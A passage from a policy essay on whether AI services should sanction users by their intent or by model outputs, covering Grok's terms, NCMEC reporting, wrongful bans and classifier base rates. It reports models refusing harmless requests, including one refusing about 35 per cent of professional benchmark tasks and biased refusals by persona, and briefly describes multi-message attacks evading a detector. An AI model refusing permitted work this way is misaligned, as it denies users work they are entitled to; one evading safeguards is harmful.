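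These terms do not cover Grok on X, which has its own terms. According to CryptoSlate's *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone*, the version that took effect on 15 January 2026 treats exchanges with AI as content for which the user is responsible. On 3 January, X's safety team had warned, much as Musk had, that it would treat anyone "using or prompting Grok to make illegal content" like someone who uploads it, which can mean permanent suspension. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) criticised the company for threatening users without announcing any change to Grok.

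X's statement is most naturally read as applying to people who use Grok to make illegal content on purpose, but a moderator could also apply it to anyone whose prompt produced such content. That reading would be unfair to users because, unlike uploaders, they cannot check the picture beforehand.

### The duty to report

American law also requires a service that finds child abuse material to report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit that runs the CyberTipline, a national reporting system. Under section 2258A of the federal criminal code, which U.S. Congress' *CyberTipline Modernization Act of 2018* (2018) amended, a provider must report "as soon as reasonably possible" after it gains actual knowledge of facts that point to an apparent offence. The provider does not have to search for such facts, though most large services do. It can be fined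 if it knowingly and wilfully fails to report.

The user's intent makes little difference to whether a provider reports an image. The provider can seldom be sure what the user wanted, and federal law shields it from most lawsuits over the reports it makes, so a cautious company will report. It could argue that an image its own model added is not evidence of a crime by the user, because the underlying offences require knowledge. The duty to report concerns images and videos of abuse, so an invented story like those in AI Dungeon would not normally trigger it.

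The statute lets the provider decide most of what a report contains. Google says its reports may include the material itself, contextual data, and information that identifies the user. If a provider sends an illegal picture and the user's name but leaves out the prompt, police will see only that the user's account contained the picture. They may have to obtain the company's records to learn that the user had asked for a picture of a beach.

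An incomplete report can also protect an offender. A Wyoming plaintiff alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make thousands of illegal images from a photograph of her at age 11. She says xAI's report contained only the original photograph, and that the company did not respond when police asked for the images Grok had made, according to Techdirt.

NCMEC passes reports to police in the United States and other countries. For example, it forwards Meta's reports to India's national cybercrime portal, according to Meta's *Our Work to Fight Child Exploitation on Our Apps* (2026). A report can lead to a device search or an arrest even though it is not a finding of guilt, and an innocent user may have to explain an image they never wanted.

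In July 2026, xAI told a Texas court that it had suspended 52,222 accounts and made 73,604 reports to NCMEC since the start of the year, leading to at least 244 arrests. That is about one known arrest for every 300 reports. Several reports may concern one offender and investigations take time, so the reports without a known arrest did not necessarily concern innocent people. The figures also do not show how many of the suspended users had asked for the content.

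National figures are not much more helpful. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* counted more than 1.5 million reports linked to generative AI in 2025, but 1.1 million came from Amazon and contained nothing investigators could act on. According to Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, Amazon's reports for the first half of the year all concerned known images found in training data, and none concerned an AI-generated image. Among the reports that did not come from Amazon, more than 7,000 involved users who generated or possessed AI-made abuse material, and more than 30,000 others involved users who attempted to generate it. The group of 7,000 could include people who received an image they had not asked for, because NCMEC's description of it does not mention intent.

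Many reports from AI companies concern files that users upload. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) records 15,079 reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2026. In 12,614 of them (84 per cent), the company had matched a file's hash, or digital fingerprint, with that of a known abuse image. A match is strong evidence about the file, but it does not show whether the user knew what it contained.

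### Mistaken bans and appeals

Mark Russo, a mobile app developer, lost access to his Google accounts because he uploaded a widely used set of AI training images to Google Drive, not knowing that it contained child abuse material. Google told him that this was a severe violation of its policies and might be illegal. He reported the dataset to a child safety organisation, which led to its removal from the site that distributed it. According to 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data*, he still could not get into his accounts for months, and he called the ban "devastating".

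The dataset, NudeNet, contains more than 700,000 images and helps researchers build tools that detect nudity. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed that it included several abuse images. Google had therefore identified the content correctly but misjudged Russo, so more accurate image recognition would not have helped him. He was in much the same position as someone whose image generator fills a folder with pictures they have not opened.

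Google's rules would have allowed a milder response. When the company finds abuse material, it may examine the surrounding files and other signals from the account, and it can issue an educational warning instead of disabling the account. A reviewer who sees that the files came from a huge research dataset on an academic file-sharing site should consider an innocent explanation. Google lets users appeal twice and add information the second time, but appeals are of limited use to someone who needs their email and work files within the week.

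Other users have been told even less. Meta banned a 21-year-old woman from Austin, Texas, for child sexual exploitation without telling her which post had broken the rules. She suspected it was some pictures of herself and another 21-year-old in bikinis. CTV News' *Meta accounts being disabled for unclear reasons* reports that Meta restored her account only after the BBC contacted its press office.

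The Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta funds to review its moderation, examined account bans for the first time in June 2026. Its *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) upheld the ban of a man who had threatened a journalist, but it also criticised Meta's wider system. The board received more than 750 eligible public comments, many from people who said Meta had wrongly banned them for child exploitation. Some said strangers had taken over their accounts. People with a grievance are the most likely to comment, so these complaints do not establish how often Meta is wrong. The board recommended letting users give written reasons when they appeal. Otherwise, a user cannot easily explain that a model added something they had not asked for.

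The other companies do let users explain themselves. On its form, OpenAI invites "any relevant context" and asks about the dates of any suspected break-in and any unauthorised charges. This tells a customer whose key was stolen what evidence to send, but OpenAI does not ask whether the model produced the content unprompted. Anthropic lets banned users appeal through a form and asks people who dispute a warning to email the details. xAI takes appeals by email. None of the five companies promises in these rules to lift a sanction if the user did not intend the violation.

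Anthropic reported that it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. About 11% of appeals succeeded, compared with about 3% in the previous six months, when it banned 1.45 million accounts. The bans include accounts opened from unsupported countries, so the figures are a poor measure of how Anthropic responds to prohibited content. Readers also can't tell from the success rate how many of the people who never appealed had done nothing wrong.

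### Blocking, reporting, suspending and suing

A service can block an output without proof of intent, as Latitude now does. It doesn't need such proof to report a user either, because the statutory duty depends only on what the provider knows about an apparent offence. Waiting until the provider is sure of a user's guilt could leave a child in danger. The provider can still reduce the risk to innocent users by sending the original prompt, any rewritten version and the output together, and by stating whether the user uploaded the material, requested it or received it without asking for it.

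Suspension is harder to classify because it serves two purposes. A temporary suspension stops the harm whatever the customer intended, as disabling a stolen key does, while a permanent ban assumes the customer is likely to offend again. An unbidden output doesn't support that assumption, so a service should have evidence that the person wanted the content before it makes a ban permanent. The evidence need not meet a criminal court's standard. A prompt that plainly asks for the material, or repeated attempts to obtain it, would be enough.

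Companies can reply that they have far too many accounts to investigate each one first, and that missing a child abuser is worse than wrongly banning a customer. This is a good reason to suspend first and investigate afterwards, but it does not justify leaving somebody like Russo locked out for months. The Oversight Board noted that, for the most serious violations, Meta has no penalty between its ordinary strikes and a permanent ban, and suggested a substantial temporary suspension where there are mitigating factors. A service could use such a suspension while it checks whether its own model added the content.

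A company that sues a user must prove intent for fraud, but generally not for breach of contract. The indemnity clause in xAI's current terms makes no exception for outputs that users never requested, but the company's suit against Terry Harwood alleges deliberate violations. xAI would have a much less sympathetic case against a customer who had made an innocent request and received prohibited content.

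## Can a service judge intent more reliably than it judges outputs?

A service that wants evidence of intent before it bans someone must get most of that evidence from software, because its staff cannot read millions of conversations. Software can use the prompt and the account's history to estimate what a user wants, or it can examine what the model produced. Both methods make mistakes, and because very few users seek prohibited content, even a small error rate can mean that most of the users flagged are innocent.

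### Refusing the request or controlling the answer

AI companies face the same choice when they train their models. Intent-centred training teaches a model to refuse requests that appear to have a harmful purpose and to answer the rest in full. Output-centred training teaches it to keep harmful material out of its answers, whatever the user seems to want.

OpenAI moved from intent-centred to output-centred training with GPT-5 in August 2025. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain the change in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. They gave o3, an earlier OpenAI model, two questions about igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. Both asked for the same technical figures, but one read like an engineering exercise and the other like a request for instructions. o3 answered the exercise in full and refused the other question. Someone preparing a firework display or building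 a bomb could have written either question, so the wording was poor evidence of purpose.

The new method changes how OpenAI rewards the model during training. One automated grader scores an answer's safety and another scores its helpfulness, each from 0 to 1. The reward is the product of the two scores, so the model learns to help as much as it safely can. A detailed answer that would help a bomb-maker might score 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, giving a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 1 for safety but only 0.1 for helpfulness, giving a reward of 0.1. An answer that withholds the figures but points the user to the safety standards for professional displays might score 1 for safety and 0.6 for helpfulness, giving a reward of 0.6.

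Intent still matters when a user states it. If someone says they want to blow up a building, OpenAI's policy requires the model to refuse even general information it would give anyone else.

Only output-centred methods can do much about unbidden content. A model that judged the purpose of the prompt "car accident" would correctly find it harmless and then draw the sexualised woman Shane Jones complained about. But Yuan and colleagues tested written answers to requests on sensitive subjects, so their results do not show how well the method prevents unrequested pictures.

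A comparison of GPT-5 Thinking and o3 used about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, two thirds of which concerned illegal activity. A model labelled each prompt benign, malicious or "dual-use", meaning that its purpose was unclear. GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. GPT-5 is also newer and more capable, so the change in safety training may explain only part of this difference.

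A controlled experiment gives better evidence. The researchers trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in the safety method. The output-centred version was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on other prompts, although it failed slightly more often on malicious requests about illegal activity. When it answered malicious prompts safely, its answers scored over a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale, because it offered warnings and alternatives where the other version refused.

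The helpfulness grader gave credit for the kind of alternatives that the new method teaches, so it may have favoured that method. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, reached similar conclusions on 2,000 prompts. They rated 90 per cent of the output-centred version's answers safe, compared with 87 per cent of the intent-centred version's. They found the output-centred answer more helpful in 53 per cent of comparisons and the intent-centred answer in 30 per cent.

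The failures also became less serious. On 620 prompts related to dangerous biology, 14.7 per cent of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7 per cent of o3's.

Controlling outputs is still far from solved. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 115 tasks, each written in benign, ambiguous and malicious versions, with five wordings of each ambiguous request. On average, the models answered all five wordings safely for only 53 per cent of the tasks. For another 25 per cent, whether the answer was safe depended on the wording. Answers that stayed on the risky topic but kept to generalities were unsafe 58 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent for answers that turned the request into a safer task. Some models also gave an unsafe answer and then, when shown the prompt again, recognised that it called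 for a limited answer or a refusal, so judging a request correctly does not guarantee a safe output.

OpenAI has since returned to judging intent, but now judges the account as well as the request. According to its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the company trained the model to refuse a broader range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. The model may therefore refuse a flagged user's request but answer the same request from someone else.

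### How often harmless requests go wrong

*Blind Refusal* (2026) explains that safety training makes models refuse some harmless requests that superficially resemble harmful ones. For example, a model may refuse to explain how to kill a computer process because the request contains the word "kill".

A low overall refusal rate can hide a much larger effect on some users, such as biologists. When Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 detects a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, it hands the request to another model. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* gives early Anthropic figures showing that more than 95 per cent of sessions had no such handoff. But according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35 per cent of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks. It had flagged science questions as biology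 or cybersecurity.

It is harder to measure how often harmless requests produce forbidden content. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same image model several times on collections with different proportions of unsafe pictures. They gave each version 1,000 safe prompts and 9,000 prompts meant to elicit unsafe images. A classifier labelled between 18 and 29 per cent of the images from the unsafe prompts as unsafe. For the safe prompts, the figure was between 0.5 and 1.5 per cent, regardless of the proportion of unsafe pictures in the training data.

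The true rate for safe prompts could be much lower, because the classifier's error rate is about as high as the measured rate. The result also depends on the classifier used. For images from the same model, four classifiers gave unsafe shares ranging from 9.2 to 19.3 per cent. None applied a legal definition, and their categories included lawful subjects such as weapons and disasters.

*InGuard* (2026) found a similar gap in five other image models. No category of harmless prompt produced risky images more than 3.2 per cent of the time, while risky prompts did so between 22 and 94 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the type of risk. These rates are for the models themselves, and a service that adds good filters should have lower ones.

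There is evidence that unbidden content occurs in text, but no good estimate of how often. *ShareChat* (2025) examined real conversations with five chatbots and found toxic replies in 3.0 to 5.8 per cent of them, depending on the detection method. Those figures include replies that users wanted. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025) analysed complaints about the companion chatbot Replika and found that 177 of them (22 per cent) described persistent, uninvited sexual advances. Some users had told the chatbot "no" or "stop". Because the study began with complaints, it cannot show how common the problem is among all users. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) found that some users of Character.AI, another companion service, were upset by unwanted sexual content, but many more were frustrated that the chatbots would not produce sexual content.

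### Ten million sessions

Suppose a service handles ten million sessions. Users seek forbidden content in 10,000 of them and succeed in 5 per cent of those, which gives 500 forbidden outputs. The system produces forbidden content unbidden in one in 20,000 of the other sessions, which adds about 500 more. If the service bans everyone who receives a forbidden output, about half of its bans are mistakes.

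The rate of one in 20,000 is an assumption that existing experiments cannot test. At that rate, the 1,000 safe prompts that Friedrich and colleagues used would almost certainly produce no forbidden images, yet their classifier flagged about ten.

Now suppose the service trains its model to refuse more reliably, so that only 0.5 per cent of deliberate attempts succeed. Those attempts produce 50 forbidden outputs instead of 500, but the 500 unbidden outputs remain, because refusing suspicious requests doesn't change what innocent ones produce. About 91 per cent of the forbidden outputs are now unbidden, so banning people for outputs is much less fair than before, even though the service is safer.

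The service could use a classifier to judge users' intent instead of judging outputs. Suppose 10,000 of its 10 million users seek forbidden content, and the classifier catches 90 per cent of them but wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 9,000 seekers and 99,900 innocent users, so only about 8 per cent of its flags would be right.

Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) illustrates it with a program that detects AI-written essays and wrongly flags 5 per cent of human-written ones. Its flags are right 95 per cent of the time when half of all essays are AI-written, but only about 16 per cent of the time when 1 per cent are.

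A classifier can therefore look far better in a test than it would in use. *Peak + Accumulation* (2026) reports that a detector for attacks that unfold over several messages caught 90.8 per cent of attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2 per cent of other conversations, which is close to the invented classifier. About one in 18 of the test conversations was an attack, and 81.5 per cent of the detector's flags were right. If only one in 1,000 were an attack, as in the invented service, about 7 per cent of its flags would be right.

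Requiring both signals works much better. If the service bans people only when they received forbidden content and the intent classifier flagged them, it bans 450 of the 500 successful seekers and about five of the 500 innocent recipients. About 99 per cent of its bans are correct.

| Basis for a ban | Sessions flagged | Sessions where the user sought the content | Share of flags that are right |
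|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden output | 1,000 | 500 | 50% |
| Forbidden output, with stronger refusals | 550 | 50 | 9% |
| Intent classifier | 108,900 | 9,000 | 8% |
| Both, with independent errors | 455 | 450 | 99% |
| Both, if the classifier flags 30% of innocent recipients | 600 | 450 | 75% |
| The same, with stronger refusals | 195 | 45 | 23% |

The 99 per cent figure holds only if the two kinds of error are independent, meaning that innocent users who receive forbidden content are no more likely than other innocent users to look guilty. They probably are more likely to. A novelist writing about abuse uses words that can both trigger a classifier and steer a model towards forbidden content. *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (2025) found that prompts describing people's looks negatively produced images that participants rated as more sexual. *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025) found that companion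 chatbots tended to match the level of sexual content and harassment in their users' messages. An intent classifier that reads the whole conversation may also flag the user for words the model wrote, as AI Dungeon's filter did.

Ambiguous requests are hard for both people and automated graders to judge. Uppaal and colleagues compared their automated grader's harm ratings with people's on a scale from 0 to 3. The average gap was 0.78 points for ambiguous requests and about 0.2 for clearly benign or malicious ones. The human raters also disagreed with each other most about the ambiguous requests. An intent classifier and an output classifier are therefore likely to fail on many of the same sessions.

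If the intent classifier flagged 30 per cent of the innocent recipients instead of 1 per cent, the service would wrongly ban about 150 people, and only 75 per cent of its bans would be right. With the stronger refusals, that share would fall to 23 per cent. The classifier might also catch fewer than 450 of the successful seekers, since people who get past a model's refusals are probably better than average at hiding what they want.

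Repeated forbidden outputs are stronger evidence of intent than a single one. If sessions are independent, an innocent user with 100 sessions has about a one in 80,000 chance of receiving forbidden content twice. Someone who seeks it 100 times, with a 5 per cent chance of success each time, has a 96 per cent chance of getting it at least twice. But the novelist's sessions are not independent, because every chapter deals with the same subject. A service that counts repeated outputs should therefore check whether they came from similar innocent prompts.

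### Objections to judging intent

*Paved with True Intents* (2026) trains classifiers to write down the user's goal before deciding whether a prompt is harmful, and finds that this makes them more accurate. This should help them distinguish a question about a sensitive subject from a request to cause harm. But a classifier that reads only the prompt can identify only the goal the prompt reveals, and users can lie about what they want. They don't need to lie to a model that has been told to assume good intentions, as Grok allegedly was in its system prompt.

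Attempts to catch liars can also hurt honest users. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's explanation that users can get round safeguards more easily when they can see them, so keeping visible safeguards robust will mean more false positives for now. Hidden safeguards can be narrower, but users who do not know a filter exists cannot complain about its mistakes.

A service can make lying harder by looking at more of what a person has written. OpenAI says it made its safeguards for Astra better at using context from several conversations. This may help to identify someone who spreads a harmful project over many chats, but it also means surveillance of innocent people's private conversations. In the invented example, staff who reviewed every flag from the intent classifier would read 99,900 innocent users' sessions.

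The service could protect privacy better by investigating intent only after the system has produced something forbidden. Staff would then review about 1,000 sessions instead of 108,900. They would miss the 9,500 people who tried to get forbidden content and failed, which is a serious drawback if those people were trying to make images of child abuse.

Judgments about intent may also treat groups unequally. In *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), models given harmless tasks along with a demographic persona, such as a Black person, refused 14.68 per cent of the time on average, far more often than without a persona. With the Black persona, some models never refused and others refused up to 40 per cent of the time. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) found that models also asked for clarification disproportionately often when users stated their identity. Asking users what they mean seems fairer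 than guessing only if the service doesn't ask some groups more often than others.

Pictures can have a similar effect. In *VISTA* (2026), the model Phi-3.5-Vision refused 65 per cent of questions about pictures of Asian people and 49 per cent of those about pictures of Middle Eastern people. Four of the six models tested refused no more than 2.2 per cent for any group, so developers can avoid most of these refusals. These experiments measured refusals rather than bans, but a service that treats a refusal as a sign of bad intent would carry the same bias into its sanctions.

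Some unfairness would remain even with a well-designed classifier. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) proves this for programs that detect AI-written essays. If some students naturally write almost exactly as an AI does, any detector that catches most AI essays must also wrongly flag most of those students' essays.

The same argument applies to prompts. Suppose that 1 per cent of innocent users, such as nurses, crime novelists and survivors of abuse, write prompts so similar to those of people seeking prohibited content that any classifier flags the two groups at rates within five percentage points of each other. A classifier that catches 90 per cent of the seekers must then flag at least 85 per cent of these innocent users, or about 85,000 of the ten million sessions. The service can reduce that number only by catching fewer seekers or by collecting more information about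 its users, which worsens the privacy problem.

### Objections to judging outputs

A filter that checks only the output cannot always determine whether it is prohibited. A nude picture may be lawful if the woman in it consented or does not exist, and a statement that a man committed fraud may be true.

Even when the software classifies an output correctly, the service may need to know who wanted it and why. *ADR* (2026) describes a system that monitors AI agents inside companies. Of the alerts that analysts reviewed, 34 per cent were real problems and 49 per cent were false alarms. In the remaining 17 per cent, the system had correctly detected suspicious activity, but nobody had meant any harm. Most of those cases came from the company's own security testers, and a more accurate output classifier would still have flagged them.

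Outputs that look harmless individually can also be harmful together. Suppose a user asks an agent to find an old school friend, and over several steps it finds her home address, her working hours and a photograph of her front door. Each item may be lawful and easy to find, but together they would be useful to a stalker, even if the user only wanted to send a birthday card. A filter that checks one answer at a time would miss this.

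Checking whole conversations only partly solves this problem. The detector in *Peak + Accumulation* missed 15 attacks that built up gradually, because their harmless opening messages diluted the warning signs in later ones. Checking whole conversations also removes much of the privacy advantage of judging outputs, since the service must keep and analyse nearly as much private material as it would need to infer intent.
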